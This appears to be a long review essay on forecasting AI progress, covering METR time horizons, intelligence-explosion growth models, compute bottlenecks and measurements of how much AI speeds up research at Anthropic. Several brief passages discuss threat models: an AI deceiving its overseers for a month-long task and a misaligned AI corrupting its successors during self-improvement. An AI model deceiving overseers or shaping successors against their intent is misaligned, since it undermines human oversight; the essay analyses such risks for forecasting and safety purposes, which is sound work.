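θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model that fails easy questions gets a low θ, and a question that strong models fail gets a high b. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests together.

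METR's curve has nearly the same form but measures difficulty by human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the trade-off. Epoch AI can combine many more tests because it doesn't need human working times, but most people would find a score of 150 much harder to interpret than a two-hour task.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had changed pace on four measures: the index, METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. Two separate lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning models", which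 work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not trained for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Their results agree partly because they test similar skills.

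Two lines with different slopes imply that progress changed pace once, whereas a curve that keeps bending upwards implies that it gets faster every year. Several upward-bending curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, so we cannot tell from these data which pattern is right. One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it had become a large part. This slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November.

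Todd notes that many people expect horizons to grow ever faster, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project with a million lines of code.

### From three hours to a working month

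Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as the target for their extrapolation. New employees start to become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a person does. Even if such a system succeeded only half the time, they could not rule out that it would transform society or be able to cause catastrophic harm.

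If the horizon is h₀ hours today and doubles every D months, it will reach 167 hours after D × log₂(167/h₀) months. METR's best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there would take a 54-fold increase, or about 5.75 doublings.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon: 3 hours 6 minutes, May 2026 | 5.75 | 40 months (September 2029) | 23 months (April 2028) | 21 months (early 2028) |
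| 50% horizon: 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | 27 months (spring 2028) | 15 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (spring 2027) |

The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the true 80% horizon in May was half the measured one, the date moves by only one doubling time, 3.6 to 7 months. Using the old growth rate instead of the new one moves the date by more than a year and a half.

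The original paper's central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success was mid-2029. Its estimate was about an even chance of reaching that point by the end of 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. So far the second projection looks more accurate.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold has also become more important. In 2025 the 50% time horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. Models' ability to complete some very long tasks has improved faster than their reliability on fairly short ones.

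Which horizon to use depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a company can check results easily, a 50% success rate is very useful, because five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The same is true for a criminal who can keep trying to break into a computer. But an AI that had to deceive its overseers for a month might get only one attempt, and even an 80% success rate would be too risky. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at the very high success rates that would matter in such a case.

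A working month is also not a known threshold for danger. If the threshold were tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, the length of task AI can complete would have to double another 3.6 times. That would add 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one.

### Too few long tasks

The very wide error range on Claude Opus 4.6's horizon came from a shortage of long tasks. In an interview that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20. A good measurement needs tasks that the model fails, and there were few left. Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. (This also makes it harder to rule out dangerous abilities.)

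Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR has therefore mostly estimated how long these tasks take people. In the January suite, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Poor estimates of task length would affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. At the fast rate, an error of that size would move the date of a one-month horizon by about four months. Stronger programmers may also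 have attempted the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not test. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimates, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

A doubling of task length also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so progress in that period may have looked faster than it was. This effect cannot explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

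Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that claims about AI improving exponentially or slowing down have no clear meaning, because no measure of AI has equal units. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. The dates in the table don't depend on equal units, since they only mark when a line reaches 167 hours. But the objection is a reason not to treat the steepness of the line as the speed at which AI is becoming dangerous.

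### Work that a computer cannot mark

A computer could mark the answers to all the tasks in the original suite, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Much real work can't be marked this way. A manager may not know what needs doing until the project is half finished, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

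Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. If that holds for real jobs, AI will reach each level of ability later than the measured trend suggests, but not by many years. If AI also improves more slowly on messy work, the delay will keep growing.

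They also gave some of METR's own programming work to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI models performed as the contractors' times would predict. METR's timings come from people new to each task, so a model's horizon may be 5 to 18 times shorter than the published one when measured against an experienced employee. Making up that difference would take 8 to 15 months at the fast rate, or 16 to 29 months at the slow one.

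OpenAI and Google have begun to publish internal data, which Naam (2026) uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI is much worse at real research work than benchmarks suggest. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's models reached 80% success only on tasks that take staff about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about nine. Naam compares these times with a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure.

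That projection exaggerates the gap. Naam converted scores on the Epoch index into time horizons, but extending METR's own 80% measurement from May at the fast rate gives only 6.4 hours by September. Todd used a similar conversion to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, twice METR's best figure in May. Even 6.4 hours is 32 times OpenAI's figure, though the employees' knowledge of their own projects may account for a good part of the difference.

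Another part may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

Taken at face value, a 12-minute horizon in autumn 2026 must double 9.7 times to reach a working month. That would take until the second half of 2029 at the fast rate and until 2032 at the slow rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected from benchmarks. If that slower growth continued, even 2032 could be too early, though four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

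METR's November update included research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings show that models are improving but don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

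Reliability matters too, because small error rates add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has only about an even chance of completing 23 steps correctly. Models do notice many of their mistakes, which is one reason horizons have grown so fast. But because they miss some, a model can solve problems that experts can't and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised for a month.

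### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and that it will transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for errors. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could reach a one-month time horizon in 2028 without transforming the economy that year, and governments would have more time to adapt than the measured trends suggest.

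The usual reply is that automating AI research requires very little adoption. An AI company already has the model, the computers and staff who want to use it, the work is mostly software, and the company doesn't need customers to agree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities there are already advancing about twice as fast as before (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI could therefore become far more capable inside one company while most hospitals and offices are still learning to use the previous version.

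This reply is convincing about adoption, but it does not address the chasm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Some of that research has checkable results, such as whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better. But there is no such check on the choice of which idea to pursue for the next six months, and the test-design results suggest that AI is still weak at this kind of decision. How fast AI research can go without people depends largely on whether a huge number of cheap experiments can replace good judgement about research directions.

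Slow adoption can even add to the danger, because AI can do harm before it is widely used, while defences only work once people adopt them. A water company that takes years to approve new software will also be slow to install AI-designed protection against cyberattacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and building it depends on slow institutions like this one.

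## Models of AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person would be better than any person at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

The argument, which Toby Ord quotes at the start of Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. Each new machine is a better designer, but it faces a harder problem because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If the problem gets harder faster than the designers get better, progress slows down.

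Most current models describe this contest with an equation adapted from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research produces economic growth:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and θ is a constant. λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers make progress 24% more slowly once software is twice as good.

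While people do the research, a fixed number of researchers will make slower and slower progress. But if AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of S takes about 13% less time than the last. With the values swapped, each takes about 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

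| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Automation can start with a burst of rapid progress even in the slowing case. Suppose λ is 0.4, β is 0.6, and a company has enough chips to multiply its research effort by 100 when AI takes over the research. Progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast (100^0.4). It then slows, but software still doubles nearly five times in the first year, which would have taken nearly five years at the old pace.

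### What stops the accelerating case

In the first column of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Nobody expects S to become infinite. There is presumably a limit to how much work AI can get out of a chip, and β would rise as software approached it. The equation could still be accurate for much of the growth before that, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

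Ord adds a second limit, the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. But designing, training and testing each new model takes time, whether people or AIs do it. If each round takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, so the total improvement in that time is finite.

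Growth can still be faster than exponential under this limit, because each round may bring a bigger improvement than the one before. So Ord's argument rules out a literal singularity but still allows a thousandfold improvement in a year or two.

### Estimating the ratio from past research

Progress accelerates once AI does the research if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from history. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the added effort must have sped up progress exactly as much as harder problems slowed it down. The ratio then equals the number of times software quality doubled for each doubling of research effort.

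The best data come from computer chess. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the records of Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change. They measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

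The median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, were above 1. But each estimate comes from comparing a single average rate of improvement with the number of people publishing on the subject.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones. These include estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

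| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

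A well-known estimate of r for the American economy as a whole is only 0.32, so software research does seem to have unusually high returns. But most of the ranges for software include 1. These estimates may also be too high, because they mostly measure research effort by counting people. Researchers' computing power grew over the same years and may have caused some of the progress attributed to them.

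Tadepalli's model also changes the standard equation, which treats research effort as a single quantity and so implies that enough first-year students could match the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

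To estimate capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. That gives a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The figure is probably too high, because Tadepalli assumed that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, and AI is weaker at research tasks that need judgement.

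Efficiency is closer to the borderline. AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, so r is only just above 1. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, which would put r between 0.5 and 2.3. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The input ranges only reflect the spread of weak published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

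An r just above 1 would also produce only slow acceleration. If β is 0.4 and r is 1.07, each doubling takes only 2% less time than the last. For the first few years after automation, the amount of research effort AI adds at the start matters much more than whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

### The computing bottleneck

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but leaves out what they need for experiments. Many sceptics regard experiments as the tighter limit. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to see whether it works. A million AI researchers could come up with a million ideas in a few hours, but the company's chips could test only a few at once.

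Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for the pace of progress is:

pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for research and L is research labour, with both set to 1 today. ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, even unlimited labour could raise the pace to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

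| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Maximum pace with today's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No maximum |

A study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

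Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58 and no bottleneck. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

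Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They lacked data on how most of the companies split their computing power between research and training, so they applied the split from one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year. They note that if the true split changed over time, the estimate of zero in particular could be badly wrong.

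In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing:

- The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, gave a median answer of six times.
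- A maximum of six times today's pace seems too low to him, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. They could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run more of them.

The last reply matters most because it challenges the assumption behind the ceiling. If each improvement in software increases the number of useful experiments as much as it increases AI labour, both inputs grow together and there is no ceiling at any elasticity. Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that better software doesn't reduce the compute these need. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of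 that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

That history is less reassuring than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from improvements that help only at larger scale. If so, the growth of training runs could have hidden a slowdown in that progress, which would appear once the supply of chips stopped growing.

The bottleneck can also turn acceleration into a slowdown without imposing a ceiling. At an elasticity of exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share, which Tadepalli's earlier analysis of Anthropic put at 0.55. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the product is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. This is less than β, so the case that accelerated in the first table now slows down.

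Davidson thinks the maximum pace is most likely more than 30 times today's, so computing power would limit the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If better algorithms increased effective compute sixfold each year, that growth would take more than six years.

The supply of chips could also grow, because AI could help design and make them and its earnings could pay for more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) modelled these wider feedback loops. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

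In a 2026 paper, two METR researchers and seven other economists reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, training, experiments and the cost of running AI. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. The authors call their numerical estimates very loose.

### The AI Futures Model

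The AI Futures Project combines these ideas in a simulation that produces dates. It has four main parts:

1. **Coding automation.** As AI takes over more programming, the company gets more coding done with the same staff, and combines this labour with its computing power to run more experiments.
2. **Research taste.** This is the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. Lifland's estimate is that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.
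3. **Effective compute.** Experiments and taste together improve the software, with diminishing returns as in Jones's equation. Better software and additional chips raise effective compute, which makes AI better at both coding and research taste.
4. **Takeoff.** After AI has automated coding, its taste continues to improve until it can do the research without people. The simulation then follows the loop to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence, unless the acceleration dies down first.

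The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The first version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. By August 2026 the authors saw two serious problems with that method, which they explain in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. First, nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons will speed up as effective compute rises, and the forecast date depends heavily on the answer.

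They therefore added two other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median values were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give a wait of 21 months from August 2026. (The full model lets the doubling time shrink as automation advances.)

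The result is not very sensitive to U. Raising U from 20 to 32, the value in the full model's median simulation, adds only three and a half months. Raising the required time horizon from a working month to a working year adds 13 months, even if horizons double every 3.6 months. Uncertainty about the present uplift matters more. The wait is 33 months if the uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4, and the evidence available in August was consistent with either.

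The third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue to the level the authors guess it will have reached when the company first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers. Each author gives uplift the most weight of the three methods.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift formula before setting his.

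In the August version, the company also has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which is close to Ord's point about generation time. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### From clearly safe to possibly lethal

The feedback loop could shorten the warning period before AI becomes an extinction-level threat. Suppose that at today's pace, three years would separate the last AI that is clearly too weak to kill everyone from the first one that might be able to. If progress became three times as fast, that interval would shrink to one year, and at ten times, to less than four months. Even the sixfold maximum suggested by the manufacturing data, if a company could get close to it, would leave only about six months.

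Governments rarely pass a law in six months, and a company that releases a new model every four months might cross the gap in one or two releases. Ord points out that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. He also expects AI capabilities to speed up more than safety research, and worries that one misaligned AI working on its successors could corrupt all of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that develops its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though it does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

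Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Other forecasters have been more doubtful. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a small pilot study from 2025 in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

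The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would follow. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, partly because the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to get in the way. If they are right about those obstacles, AI could make years of software progress in a few months and still lack the means to kill everyone.

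## Measuring how far AI already speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers. That speedup is hard to measure, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

### A trial of experienced developers

The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through bugs and feature requests, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

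The developers used early-2025 models, so the measured slowdown is out of date. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up still matters, because most newer estimates of AI's speedup come from asking people how much it helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. People who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so a small slowdown is still possible. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many more developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they may be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and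 it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

The team thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Trials like this will become harder to run as AI improves, because they need people to do some of their work without it.

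### What people report

In a survey conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ widely. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but gains little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

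Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, but METR's trial, which involved different people, found that AI was slowing developers down at that time. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

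### Anthropic's own figures

In a small survey of Anthropic staff in February 2026, the median researcher said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. In March, about 130 people answered a poll on the office chat system, and their typical answer was that the newer Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. By autumn, staff were informally reporting a figure of about 12 times, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

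Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all their AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Todd reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and estimated the true uplift at about 1.6 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

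In METR's trial, people overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their estimated fourfold gain would be a little under threefold. But nobody knows whether the error is the same for people who use AI all day.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure than uplift. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The share passed 90% in September, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But this share does not measure how much faster programmers work. If AI wrote 99% of a company's code but the programmers spent all day correcting it, they might be no faster than before.

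The amount of code per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Infobae reports that the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

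In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the estimate depends on how well they judge work that Claude took part in. The rise is more informative than the level if the models applied the same standard in both months.

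Having Claude lead 26% of the work would not by itself make research much faster. If people would otherwise have led all the work, and if supervising Claude took no time, they could spend their time on the other 74% and the company would get 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). The true gain could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

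Claude's results on Anthropic's internal tests also improved quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In a test of speeding up AI training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

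### From more code to faster progress

An engineer who produces eight times as much code does not do eight times as much research. Nor does a company improve its models eight times as fast because its researchers work eight times as fast. Kwa (2026) works through the first of these steps with a standard formula from economics:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

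The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. If it replaces them badly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. They spend the time they save on other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code replaces other work very well, they code almost all day, so AI need only have made coding about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

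The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and correcting for this lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be wordier. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and correcting for that too lowers the estimate to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

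Tadepalli's model gave research labour an exponent of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 in research labour makes software improve 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of software improvement would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Finally, models also get better because companies train them with more computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase. If software accounts for a share s of overall progress and begins to improve x times as fast, the overall pace becomes:

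1 + s(x − 1)

If eight times as much code makes software improve 1.8 times as fast, and software accounts for half to two thirds of the improvement in models, then models would improve only about 40–50% faster.

Using the third quarter's 45 instead of 8 gives roughly a doubling of overall progress. That result is less reliable, because code output per person rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and much of the extra may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

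### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The alternative is to measure progress itself and then ask what caused it. Anthropic invited METR to do this, and METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

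According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. They also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

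Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared the rate at which scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rate after that.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
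| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one.

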